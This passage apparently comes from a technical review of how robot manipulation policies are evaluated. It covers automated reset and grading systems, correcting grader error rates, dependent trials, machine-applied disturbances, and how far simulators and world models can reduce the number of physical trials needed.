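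A robot team could run a similar test by choosing one nudge strength that causes some drops, fitting the curve only to slips below 15 mm, and checking whether it predicts the number of drops. An accurate prediction would support the method for that nudge, but gentler nudges might make the cup fall in a different way.

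## How far can robots reset and score their own trials?

Graded scores and timings provide more information per trial, but a person still has to set up the scene, watch the robot and judge the result. Several teams have tried to make the robot do these jobs. AutoEval resets simple scenes with a learned policy, HALTER plans longer resets from a set of learned skills, and ScaleEvals works without resets. All three were designed for ordinary evaluation, in which nobody disturbs the robot.

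### Undoing the last task

AutoEval suits tasks that can end in only a few ways, such as opening a drawer or putting a plastic eggplant in a sink. After each rollout, a model classifies the camera image as success or failure. A separate reset policy then undoes the task, for example by taking the eggplant out of the sink, and the system checks whether the scene is ready. If about three resets in a row fail, or the motors don't recover from a fault, the system messages a person on call.

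Zhou and colleagues estimate that setup takes one to three hours of human work per task. A person steers the arm through 50 to 100 resets, starting from scenes left by both successful and failed rollouts, and the team fine-tunes OpenVLA on the recordings. The person also collects about 1,000 images of finished and unfinished tasks, which the team uses to train a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images, to detect whether the drawer is open. The team deploys the reset policy and the success classifier only after each is right more than 95% of the time.

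In a 24-hour test of AutoEval, one robot ran about 850 drawer episodes and needed three interventions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that AutoEval cuts human time by more than 99%. They assume that each intervention takes one minute, and that help arrives in half an hour by day but can take eight hours at night. By their estimate, a day with three stoppages leaves 19 hours of testing and requires three minutes of human work. A person would need about 16 hours to run the same trials.

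The 99% saving excludes setup time. Counting three hours of setup against the first day lowers the saving to 81%, though it rises with each further day of use. The estimate also depends on a count of only three interventions, which has a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.8. Nine interventions would still take only nine minutes of work, but the robot could spend more than half the day waiting for them.

### Planning a reset from short skills

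Longer tasks can fail at more points. When a robot fails at Jiang and colleagues' task of shutting a lemon in a drawer, it may leave the drawer open or shut and the lemon on its plate, on the table or in the drawer. A single reset policy would need demonstrations of how to return to the start from every combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the task.

HALTER instead learns short skills, such as opening the drawer or moving the lemon from the table to the plate. The team trained 12 skills for two scenes, using 30 to 50 demonstrations per skill. A language model then chooses which skills to run and in what order. The right choice depends on where each object is, but a closed drawer hides the lemon from the cameras. HALTER therefore records the objects and their relations every two seconds during the rollout, so the lemon's location is still on record after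 the drawer closes. When the team updated this record too rarely, the reset success rate on the drawer task fell from 88% to 48%.

Across 100 episodes of four tasks, 76% of HALTER's resets succeeded, compared with 52% for an AutoEval-style policy trained separately for each task. On three new tasks with the same objects but different goals, HALTER reset 75% of scenes without new demonstrations, while the AutoEval-style policy reset 1%.

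Interventions fell from 100 to 25 and operator time from 88 minutes to 24, but each cycle took 121 seconds instead of 53. The 24-minute figure assumes each intervention takes as long as one manual reset and excludes time lost to waiting and interruptions. An operator called once every four episodes has to stay nearby but could probably look after several robots.

The published totals can also be used to estimate how many failed resets went unnoticed. In HALTER's 100 episodes, 24 resets failed, the system asked for help 25 times, and its check of the finished scene was wrong 9 times. If it asked for help exactly when that check rejected the scene, it must have accepted four scenes that were not ready and rejected five that were. The same calculation for the AutoEval-style policy gives 12 accepted scenes that were not ready. Any trial that followed one of these would have started from the wrong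 setup without anyone knowing.

### Carrying on from wherever the robot stopped

Sandhu and colleagues avoid resets by giving the robot a new task in the scene that the last task left. If a banana is beside a plate, a vision-language model may generate the instruction to put the banana on the plate. The model also estimates the task's difficulty and writes two to four yes/no questions about progress, such as whether the robot picked up the banana. After the rollout, another model answers the questions from video frames, and the answers give a progress score. Acrylic walls keep the objects within reach.

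Each policy gets different tasks, so software pairs similar rollouts by action, object and difficulty, then ranks the policies by which rollout in each pair made more progress. The ranking of the five policies settled after about 100 rollouts each, and it differed in only one place from the ranking in a conventional 20-task test, where the team reset the scenes by hand.

ScaleEvals and conventional evaluation produced different success rates. The best policy succeeded in 13% of ScaleEvals rollouts and 32% of conventional ones, and the weakest in 0.6% and 12.5%. Neither set of figures is wrong, because the tasks were different. But a ScaleEvals success rate measures performance on a stream of tasks that changes with the objects on the table, so it can't show that a robot drops a particular cup less than once in 100 handovers. Sandhu and colleagues recommend using the system to screen policies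 before controlled manual tests.

Coding agents can also write the reset programs. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), they write programs that find objects, plan the arm's motion and retry after a failure. One program pulls a graphics card out of its slot on a motherboard and puts it in position for the next attempt. The agents' target was 50 consecutive episodes without a failure. By the zero-failure bound, a program that meets this target on its first 50 episodes could still fail up to 5.8% of the time.

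### The saving is mostly labour

| System | Trials per intervention | Human time, automated and by hand | Time taken, automated and by hand |
|---|---:|---|---|
| AutoEval | about 280 | 3 minutes, 16 hours | 19 hours, 16 hours |
| HALTER | 4 | 24 minutes, 88 minutes | 121 seconds, 53 seconds per cycle |
| ScaleEvals | about 105 | 5 minutes, 4 hours per 100 trials | 23.0 an hour, 14.8 an hour |

Only ScaleEvals is faster than a person. It is 55% faster because it skips the resets. AutoEval is slightly slower than a person, and HALTER takes more than twice as long per cycle.

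At AutoEval's rate of 850 trials a day, the 299 trials without a failure needed to exclude a 1% failure rate take 8.4 hours, and the 2,995 needed to exclude 0.1% take 85 hours, or three and a half days. The larger test would need about 11 interventions. If waiting for help takes up five hours a day, that test would take four and a half days, plus pauses for the motors to cool. Zhou and colleagues also give a more cautious rate of 500 trials a day, at which it would take six days.

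These times are much shorter than the 20 and 202 hours calculated earlier from NVIDIA's conventional test, mainly because opening a drawer is a short task. A person would need about 71 hours for the same 2,995 drawer trials, or 12 working days at six hours a day. The robot finishes sooner because it can work through the night.

Automation also makes extra robots worth buying. In the earlier cost example, a second robot halved the wait but saved no labour. If every 100 rollouts took five minutes of human attention, as in ScaleEvals, ten stations would need about 12 minutes of attention an hour in total.

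### When the grader is wrong

An automatic grader can be right most of the time and still give a badly wrong failure rate. Sandhu and colleagues had people check 1,454 of their grader's yes/no answers, and the people agreed with 90.7% of them. The grader answered "yes" for 94.5% of the steps the robots had completed, but only two-thirds of its "yes" answers were correct. These figures imply that the grader marked about 10% of the uncompleted steps as complete. They also imply that the robots had completed only about 18% of the steps, so a grader that always answered "no" would have agreed with people about 82% of the time. The errors clustered in tasks like opening and rotating things, where depth or contact was hard to see in the video.

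AutoEval also overcounts successes. Over six policies and five tasks, it counted 408 successes in 1,500 trials, compared with 379 in human-run tests. Most of the individual results matched exactly, but for one policy folding a cloth, AutoEval counted 12 successes in 50 where people counted 3. A closer look at 50 eggplant trials found three false successes that followed failed resets. If the eggplant is still in the sink when a trial begins, the trial looks like a success whatever the robot does.

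Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a robot runs 1,000 trials with a true failure rate of 1%, and the grader catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of successes.

| | Grader reports a failure | Grader reports a success |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 real failures | 8 | 2 |
| 990 real successes | about 50 | about 940 |

The grader reports a failure rate of 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate. About six of every seven reported failures are false alarms. If the true failure rate were 30%, the same grader would report 27.5%, which is close enough for many purposes.

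A team that knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. Let $s$ be the share of failures it catches, $f$ the share of successes it wrongly flags, and $q$ the failure rate it reports. Then $q = sp + f(1-p)$, and solving for the true failure rate gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.0575 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.01.$$

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. It removes the bias but not the noise that the false alarms add. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so these 1,000 trials measure the failure rate about as precisely as roughly 100 correctly graded ones. The estimate is also very sensitive to $f$. A team that believed $f$ was 4% when it was 5% would calculate a failure rate of 2.3%. Even if the team measured $f$ by checking 500 successful trials by hand, its value for $f$ would still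 have a standard error of one percentage point.

It is usually better to have a person review every trial the grader flags. In the example, that means watching 58 videos to find the 8 real failures. The reviewer never sees the two failures the grader missed, so the bound on the failure rate has to allow for them. If the grader catches 80% of failures and the reviewer confirms none, excluding a 1% failure rate takes 373 trials, compared with 299 if the grader caught every failure. The team can check the 80% figure by staging some failures and counting how many the grader catches, as long as the staged failures resemble real ones.

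Reviewing every trial may also be practical. Zhou and colleagues say that checking 50 AutoEval trials takes one or two minutes, so 1,000 would take 20 to 40 minutes. That pace works for drawer trials, because the first and last images show clearly whether the drawer is open, but a reviewer would miss a robot dropping a cup and picking it up again. Watching 30 seconds of video per trial would take over eight hours for 1,000 trials, still far less than the 40 hours of active work that the conventional NVIDIA test would need.

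Adding a second automatic grader helps less than it seems to. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026), a project on simulated factory work, warns that language models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't show that they are right. It suggests combining their judgments with a small number of independent labels. One simple way is to take the grader's failure rate and add the average difference between the human and grader labels on the trials a person has checked. When failures are this rare, the combined estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. If a person checked 200 of the 1,000 trials in the example, the combined estimate would have a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 0.7 for the 200 human labels alone, because the grader's false alarms add more noise than its extra trials remove.

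### Trials that share a scene

When nobody restores the scene between trials, each trial depends on the ones before it. A robot that pushes a block into a corner may fail to pick it up in every later trial. A clumsy policy can also make its own test harder by leaving a mess, or easier if the task generator responds to the mess with simpler tasks. Sandhu and colleagues alternated policies over 530 rollouts and matched similar tasks, but they acknowledge that this only reduces the dependence.

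The robots in HolidayFactory's benchmark load conveyors and tend presses for hours, and nothing resets the scene between jobs. Holiday Robotics recommends using the whole run, meaning the series of jobs after one fresh start, as the unit of statistical analysis. Otherwise the analysis has to model the dependence between jobs, and the standard corrections for it can be unreliable with only a few runs. Sequential tests also have to account for this dependence. The company has not yet compared policies this way, so the number of runs needed to tell two policies apart is unknown.

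Suppose a team does ten runs of 100 trials each, with a full manual reset before each run. The average failure rate is 10%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between runs. The standard error is then $6/\sqrt{10} = 1.9$ points, and a 95% interval based on the ten runs goes from 5.7% to 14.3%. Treating the 1,000 trials as independent would give an interval less than half as wide, from 8.1% to 11.9%. The nine extra resets are worth doing because a single run of 1,000 trials would give no direct measure of how much runs differ.

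Running trials without resets can also change what counts as a failure. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the arm returns to its starting position once, at the beginning of the evaluation, and then works continuously. A trajectory fails only if a person has to step in, for example to reposition an object, so a robot that drops a part five times and then inserts it succeeds. The paper also excludes trajectories in which the robot pushed hard enough to dislodge the fixtures, which would be some of the most important results in a test for rough handling.

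If trials in an adversarial test share a scene, a push that knocks a cup behind a tray also makes the next undisturbed trial harder. Choosing "push" or "no push" at random for each trial then no longer gives a fair comparison. The team would have to reset the scene after each push or assign pushes to whole runs.

### Disturbing the robot without a tester

Most of the labour saving disappears if a person has to apply the disturbances. At ScaleEvals' pace, 100 rollouts would occupy a tester for 4.3 hours, slightly more than the 4 active hours of the conventional test. The robot also can't work overnight unless somebody stays with it.

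None of the three systems replaces the tester. Zhou and colleagues say that AutoEval doesn't support controlled changes to camera angle, lighting, table texture or distracting objects, and that adding them may take major engineering work. They also make their scenes hard to disturb by taping the drawer and cloth to the table and limiting how hard the joints can press. Like ScaleEvals' acrylic walls, the tape prevents some of the mess that an adversarial test would cause, along with some of the failures that testers would be looking for.

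Disturbed scenes are harder to reset, too. AutoEval's reset policy learns from the scenes that ordinary rollouts leave, and HALTER's tests show that such a policy can do badly when a task ends differently. HALTER can recombine its skills, but it needs the right ones. If a shove tips a pot onto its side and HALTER has no skill for standing it upright, the operator has to do it. Even a robot with the right skills may be slow. In *Imagining Recovery*, moving one object back took a median of 46.6 seconds, including planning. At that pace, putting back three objects would take over two minutes.

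Emergency stops would also interrupt the test more often. In the same study, a robot without the recovery method ran 100 trials in which the instruction changed, the arm jolted or the operator moved the objects. It succeeded in 21, and another 21 ended in a collision or an emergency stop. If a person had to step in after each collision or emergency stop, an automatic adversarial test would stop about once every five trials, compared with once every 280 for AutoEval's drawer.

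Software can already supply some disturbances. In *Imagining Recovery*, the controller jolts the arm by a random displacement at each of its six joints, up to about 18 degrees, and rejects any jolt that would bring the gripper within 10 cm of the table. The robot completed 9 of 20 trials after a jolt, and 19 or 20 of 20 without one. *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026), a method for retrying failed tasks, adds smoothed offsets to the commanded motion of a real gripper. A tester could use the same mechanism to push a robot off course, although a person still judged success in that study. Disturbing the commands tests how the policy recovers from being in the wrong place, but it can't fully reproduce an outside force, which may loosen the robot's grip or make its motors cut out.

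A team needs hardware to apply an outside force without a person. In *STDArm* (2025), a programmable screw drive slides the arm's base at 12 cm a second while the policy works. The drive can repeat a motion far more exactly than a person can, but it can't do other things a person can, such as take a cup out of the gripper. *STDArm* used it only in a supporting experiment and relied on a person's natural movement elsewhere.

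A second robot arm can act as the adversary. In *Supervision via Competition* (Pinto, Davidson and Gupta, 2016), one arm of a two-armed robot grasped an object and the other tried to snatch it. The attacking arm chose among 36 ways to grip and pull, combining nine positions with four angles. In another version, the robot shook the object in its own gripper, choosing among 15 combinations of hand position and direction. The attacker began with random moves, and a neural network learned from the results which were most likely to succeed. The attacks were used for training, and robots that practised against an attacker grasped 82% of unfamiliar objects, compared with 68% for robots that practised without one.

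The same arrangement would suit testing. Software that picks from 36 moves can record the probability of each choice, which allows the reweighting described earlier. Reweighting also requires the software to leave every relevant move some chance of selection, even after it has learned which one works best. The gripper's force sensor could detect whether the object is still in its grip, though Pinto and colleagues warn that such sensors often register an unstable grasp as a good one.

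A machine with 36 moves can't generate new ones, so a human tester is still needed to find new weaknesses. But the tester doesn't have to do all the repetitions. Once a person has found a pull that makes the robot drop a cup, a team could program the second arm to repeat it hundreds of times, with someone on call to pick up cups that fall on the floor.

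## Can simulation and chosen test conditions reduce the physical trials needed?

Even when a machine applies the disturbances, every physical trial takes robot time and wears the gripper. A simulated trial costs almost nothing once a team has built the simulator. Teams have therefore tried adding simulated results to a few real ones and using models to choose which real trials to run.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

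A simulator can run thousands of trials, but its failure rate may be wrong by an unknown amount. *Prediction-powered inference* corrects that rate much as a sample of human labels can correct an automatic grader's. It measures the error on a small set of paired trials, in which the team runs the same scene in simulation and on the robot. Let $y$ be the real outcome and $f$ the simulated one, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. With $n$ paired trials and $N$ further simulated ones, the estimated failure rate is

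$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i).$$

If the simulated robot fails 20% of the time, and the real robot fails 8 points more often than the simulated one in the paired trials, the estimate is 28%. Its variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(y-f)}{n}.$$

Running more simulations reduces the first term but not the second. The $n$ real trials alone would give a variance of $\text{Var}(y)/n$, so the simulator helps only if $\text{Var}(y-f)$ is smaller than $\text{Var}(y)$.

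Suppose a robot drops the cup in 30% of bumps, and a team runs 60 paired trials and 2,000 simulated ones. The table compares two simulators in which the robot also drops the cup 30% of the time.

| | Both fail | Only the real robot fails | Only the simulated robot fails | Standard error | Equivalent real trials |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No simulator | – | – | – | 5.9 points | 60 |
| Good simulator | 25% | 5% | 5% | 4.2 points | 119 |
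| Poor simulator | 10% | 20% | 20% | 8.2 points | 31 |

The good simulator nearly doubles the value of the real trials. The poor one has the right overall failure rate but doesn't fail in the same trials as the real robot, so using it is worse than using the real trials alone.

A team can limit the harm to its estimate by giving the simulator less weight when simulated outcomes correlate poorly with real ones. With the best weighting and unlimited simulation, the variance falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. A correlation of 0.7 would reduce the real trials needed by about half, and one of 0.3 by only 9%. But the team has to estimate the correlation from the same few paired trials, and an error in that estimate can make the confidence interval too narrow.

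### What SureSim saved

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied this method to a real arm picking up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Their system, SureSim, used a 3D model of each object made from a single photograph. The team matched the simulated cameras, table and background to the laboratory. They gave each real run a partial score for how far the robot got, and paired it with the average simulated score from 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square, because a single simulated run predicts a single real run poorly.

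The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested it on the other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval was 14% narrower than with real trials alone. Real trials alone would have needed about 80 objects to reach the same precision, so simulation reduced the hardware trials needed by just over 25%. For a version of π0 trained on several objects, the reduction was just over 20%.

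The variances suggest that a larger saving in physical trials was possible. For the first policy, $\text{Var}(y)$ was 0.104 and $\text{Var}(y-f)$ was 0.054, which would allow a saving of nearly half. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials, without a normal approximation, and that guarantee probably accounts for much of the gap between the possible and actual savings.

In a third test, the team restricted π0 to three easy starting positions, where its average score was 98.3%. The real scores varied little ($\text{Var}(y)$ was 0.014), and the simulator couldn't predict the few low ones. The difference between real and simulated scores varied more ($\text{Var}(y-f)$ was 0.029), so adding simulations did not narrow the interval.

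Even when simulation reduces the number of physical trials, the savings may not cover the cost of the simulator. Saving 15 of 75 trials with π0 would be worth about $160 at the prices in the earlier cost example, or roughly three hours of one person's time. The saving for the first policy is larger, about $1,080, because testing 20 fewer objects at five rollouts each avoids 100 rollouts. Modelling 120 objects and calibrating the scene could easily cost more than that. A team can reuse the simulator for later policies, but each new policy needs its own paired trials.

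### When failures are rare

The 98.3% result points to a general problem with rare failures. Suppose the real failure rate is $p$, and the simulator reproduces a share $s$ of real failures but also fails in a share $g$ of the trials where the real robot succeeds. When failures are rare,

$$\text{Var}(y-f) \approx p(1-s) + g, \qquad \text{Var}(y) \approx p.$$

The simulator therefore helps only if $g$ is smaller than $sp$, that is, if its false alarms are rarer than the real failures it reproduces. The table shows the effect for a robot that fails in 1% of trials, assuming unlimited simulation.

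| Real failures reproduced | False alarms among real successes | Real trials needed, compared with no simulator |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 0% | 0.2 times |
| 80% | 0.5% | 0.7 times |
| 80% | 5% | 5 times |
| 0% | 0% | the same |
| 0% | 1% | twice |

If the simulator predicts no failures, $y-f$ equals $y$, and the correction term keeps all the variance of the real trials. This could easily happen if the robot drops cups because a motor cuts out and the simulator doesn't model motor faults.

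To rely on the favorable result in the first row, a team would have to show that its simulator performs as well as that row assumes. In 300 paired trials, a robot with a 1% failure rate fails about three times, which is too few to establish that the simulator catches 80% of failures.

The problem is worse for a team that wants an upper bound on the failure rate. Every real failure either has a matching simulated failure or doesn't, so

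$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{real failure, simulated success}).$$

A million clean simulated runs make the first term, the failure rate in simulation, almost zero, but only paired trials can limit the second, the rate of physical failures that the simulator misses. If 300 paired trials contain no failure of either kind, the second term could still be as high as 1%. Excluding a failure rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence would take 2,995 clean paired trials, which is as many physical trials as a team would need without a simulator. A team could claim a tighter upper limit on the failure rate only by relying on other evidence that the simulator doesn't miss failures.

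### Forecasting which conditions break a policy

A model that can't replace real trials may still show where to run them. Majumdar and colleagues forecast the effect of a changed scene without running the robot in it. Their method, RoboART, works as follows:

1. An image-editing model changes photographs from the start of ordinary runs, for example by making the light blue. A second model rejects poor edits.
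2. The policy's own neural network converts each edited photograph into a list of numbers, and the software measures how far this is from the lists for ordinary photographs.
3. The software flags a photograph if the distance exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold so that the share of ordinary photographs flagged matches the policy's ordinary failure rate.
4. The share of edited photographs flagged is the predicted failure rate in the new condition.

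The team checked forecasts for twelve changes on two policies, running at least 20 real trials for each combination and more than 500 in total. The changes covered lighting, table colour, table height, distracting objects and a person nearby. The rank correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second, with average errors of 10 and 19 percentage points. Majumdar and colleagues describe errors of this size as roughly what noise in 20 trials would produce. This is reasonable for the first policy, since noise alone would give an average error of up to about 9 points, but the second policy's error is about twice that.

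The paper doesn't report how many trials the forecasts save. A team that trusted the ranking and ran 20 trials on each of the three conditions forecast to be worst would need 60 trials instead of 240. It could miss a harmful condition ranked fourth or lower, so a few trials on the other conditions would be sensible.

RoboART uses only the first image, so it can't predict the effect of a heavier cup that looks the same, or of a shove halfway through the task. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) simulated the whole run. They used a *world model*, a neural network that generates the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned motion. The policy plans its next motion from the generated images, and the loop continues for eight seconds.

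This system correctly ranked new backgrounds, distracting objects and unfamiliar target objects by how much they hurt one policy's performance. The correlation with real success rates was 0.86, though over only a handful of conditions. The system also found unsafe behaviour: the simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. A real robot did the same in both cases when tested with props. Simulation is a good way to show that a failure can happen, because the search endangers nobody and one real run is enough to confirm the result.

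### Choosing the next trial

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) chooses conditions while the test is running. An evaluator starts with 30 random combinations of object position, table height and camera view. Software then fits a statistical model that predicts the robot's score for every other combination and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The evaluator runs the combination expected to be most informative, adds the result to the data and repeats, up to 100 trials. The best-performing version uses several neural networks to predict the score and picks a combination where their predictions differ.

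To test the method, the team first ran π0 once in nearly every feasible combination of test conditions for three tasks, a total of 2,331 real trials. They then replayed these results as if an evaluator had chosen them one at a time. With 60 to 80 chosen trials, the model usually predicted scores as accurately as with 100 random ones. Random testing still performed well, and some ways of choosing trials did no better.

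The replay doesn't account for the time needed to change the setup between trials. Raising a table or moving a camera usually takes longer than moving a block, and a method that jumps between combinations may require many such changes. Testers can draw all the trials of a random test in advance and group them by table height, but an adaptive method picks later trials as results come in. The study also treated the robot's score in each combination as fixed, because π0 behaved consistently when the team repeated a scene. Hand-applied shoves vary much more, so a tester might have to repeat each one before the model could learn from it.

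Testers can still use the map of scores to correct their intuition. π0 was most sensitive to object position and least sensitive to table height, whereas changing the table height badly hurt the performance of the policy that Majumdar and colleagues studied. The policies and the sizes of the changes differed, so a list of dangerous conditions from one robot may be a poor guide to another.

### More failures, but not the failure rate

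Running more trials in risky conditions finds failures faster but makes the raw failure rate misleading. Suppose a robot meets 100 conditions equally often. It fails 40% of the time in five of them and 1% of the time in the other 95, so its overall failure rate is 2.95%. A team that knows which five are risky runs 50 of its 100 trials in those five and spreads the other 50 over the rest.

| | 100 random trials | 100 chosen trials |
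|---|---:|---:|
| Expected failures | 3 | 20 or 21 |
| Expected raw failure rate | 2.95% | 20.5% |
| Standard error after weighting back to normal use | 1.7 points | 1.4 points |

The chosen trials find about seven times as many failures, but they estimate the overall failure rate only about as precisely as 150 random trials would. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 95 ordinary conditions, which now get fewer trials.

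*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses this weighting. A neural network scores each possible condition by risk. The software draws risky conditions more often, but gives every condition some chance of selection, as the weighting requires, and records the probability of each draw. In one simulated task, it chose among 1,331 pushes of different strength and direction. The purpose was to collect training data, but a tester could choose pushes in the same way.

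Liao and colleagues' method has no such random draw after the first 30 trials. A team could instead average the model's predicted scores over the conditions expected in use, but the estimate would depend on the model being right about untested conditions.

### Do simulated failures happen on real robots?

The clearest case-by-case comparison comes from a small wheeled rover following a taped track. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) added patches of noise to the rover's camera images and recorded whether it left the track. The team ran each noise pattern twice in simulation, chose 30 that had made the simulated rover fail and 30 that hadn't, and tested each of the 60 once on the real rover. The table counts each simulated run separately.

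| | Real rover failed | Real rover stayed on track |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simulated rover failed | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on track | 28 | 31 |

The real rover failed 95% of the time when the simulated one failed, but it also failed 47% of the time when the simulated one stayed on the track. The real track's tighter bends may have caused some of these missed failures. A team looking for failures would waste very few real trials if it tested only where this simulator predicts them. The simulator would not reduce the number of real trials needed to estimate the failure rate from a sample like this, because the variance of the difference between real and simulated outcomes, $\text{Var}(y-f)$, is 0.215 in these results, while the variance of the real outcomes alone, $\text{Var}(y)$, is 0.203.

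Fitting a simulator to real runs can make its results much more reliable. *RoboBuilder* (2026) describes software that designs small vehicles and climbing machines. Before the team fitted its simulator to real runs, none of 15 simulated successes also succeeded on the real course. Afterwards, 57 of 86 did, though the other third failed. The changes included joints that come apart under impact and a battery whose voltage sags under load. Fitting the simulator required physical trials.

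Success rates predicted by learned world models correlate strongly with real ones in some comparisons. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) trained its model, *HF-WM*, on deliberately altered robot motions so that it would learn what failures look like. The model's predicted success rates for six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates, over 90 matched sessions per policy. But the model was given the complete sequence of motions for each session and only had to predict their effects. In an adversarial test, the simulator also has to show the policy what happened after a shove so that the policy can react.

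*PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 across a range of policies, and its predicted mix of failure types broadly matched the real one. It was trained on data from a robot playing with objects by itself, which presumably included many failed grasps.

A high correlation across policies doesn't mean that a model can predict individual trials. If a simulator matched every policy's real success rate but picked the failed trials at random, the correlation across policies would be perfect, but the simulator would be useless for prediction-powered inference, like the poor simulator in the bump example.

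World models can also overestimate or underestimate success rates. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were on the real robot, while the Gemini Robotics Team's model made policies look worse. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), a common cause of overestimates is that a model shows a completed grasp when the gripper has missed. Extra training on altered motions cut the average error in success rate, measured against a physics simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

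The least favourable evidence concerns small changes that turn success into failure, which adversarial testers look for. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) chose 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes between which a policy's success rate changed sharply in a physics simulator. They then ran seven world models on each pair. The world models understated the change in 400 of the 420 comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a fall of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement.

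The reference was itself a simulator, and because the pairs were selected for large changes, any imperfect model is likely to understate those changes somewhat. But when the team repeated the runs in the physics simulator, the changes were nearly the same, so luck in the original runs doesn't explain the gap. The team also compared six of the models with a real humanoid robot sweeping rubbish and collecting clothes. Runs could fail because the robot chose the wrong action or because it carried out the right one badly, and the models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by 9 to 24 percentage points on average.

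None of these comparisons involved a person shoving a robot arm or pulling an object from its grip. The Gemini Robotics Team reports that its model is weak at simulating contact with small objects and sometimes made a new object appear beside the gripper. A nudged grasp depends on such contact, so agreement between simulated and physical results for backgrounds and distracting objects is weak evidence that a simulator can predict the effect of a nudge. To use a simulator for nudges, a team would have to run the same programmed nudge in simulation and on the physical robot, then publish the results pair by pair, as the rover study did for its noise patterns.
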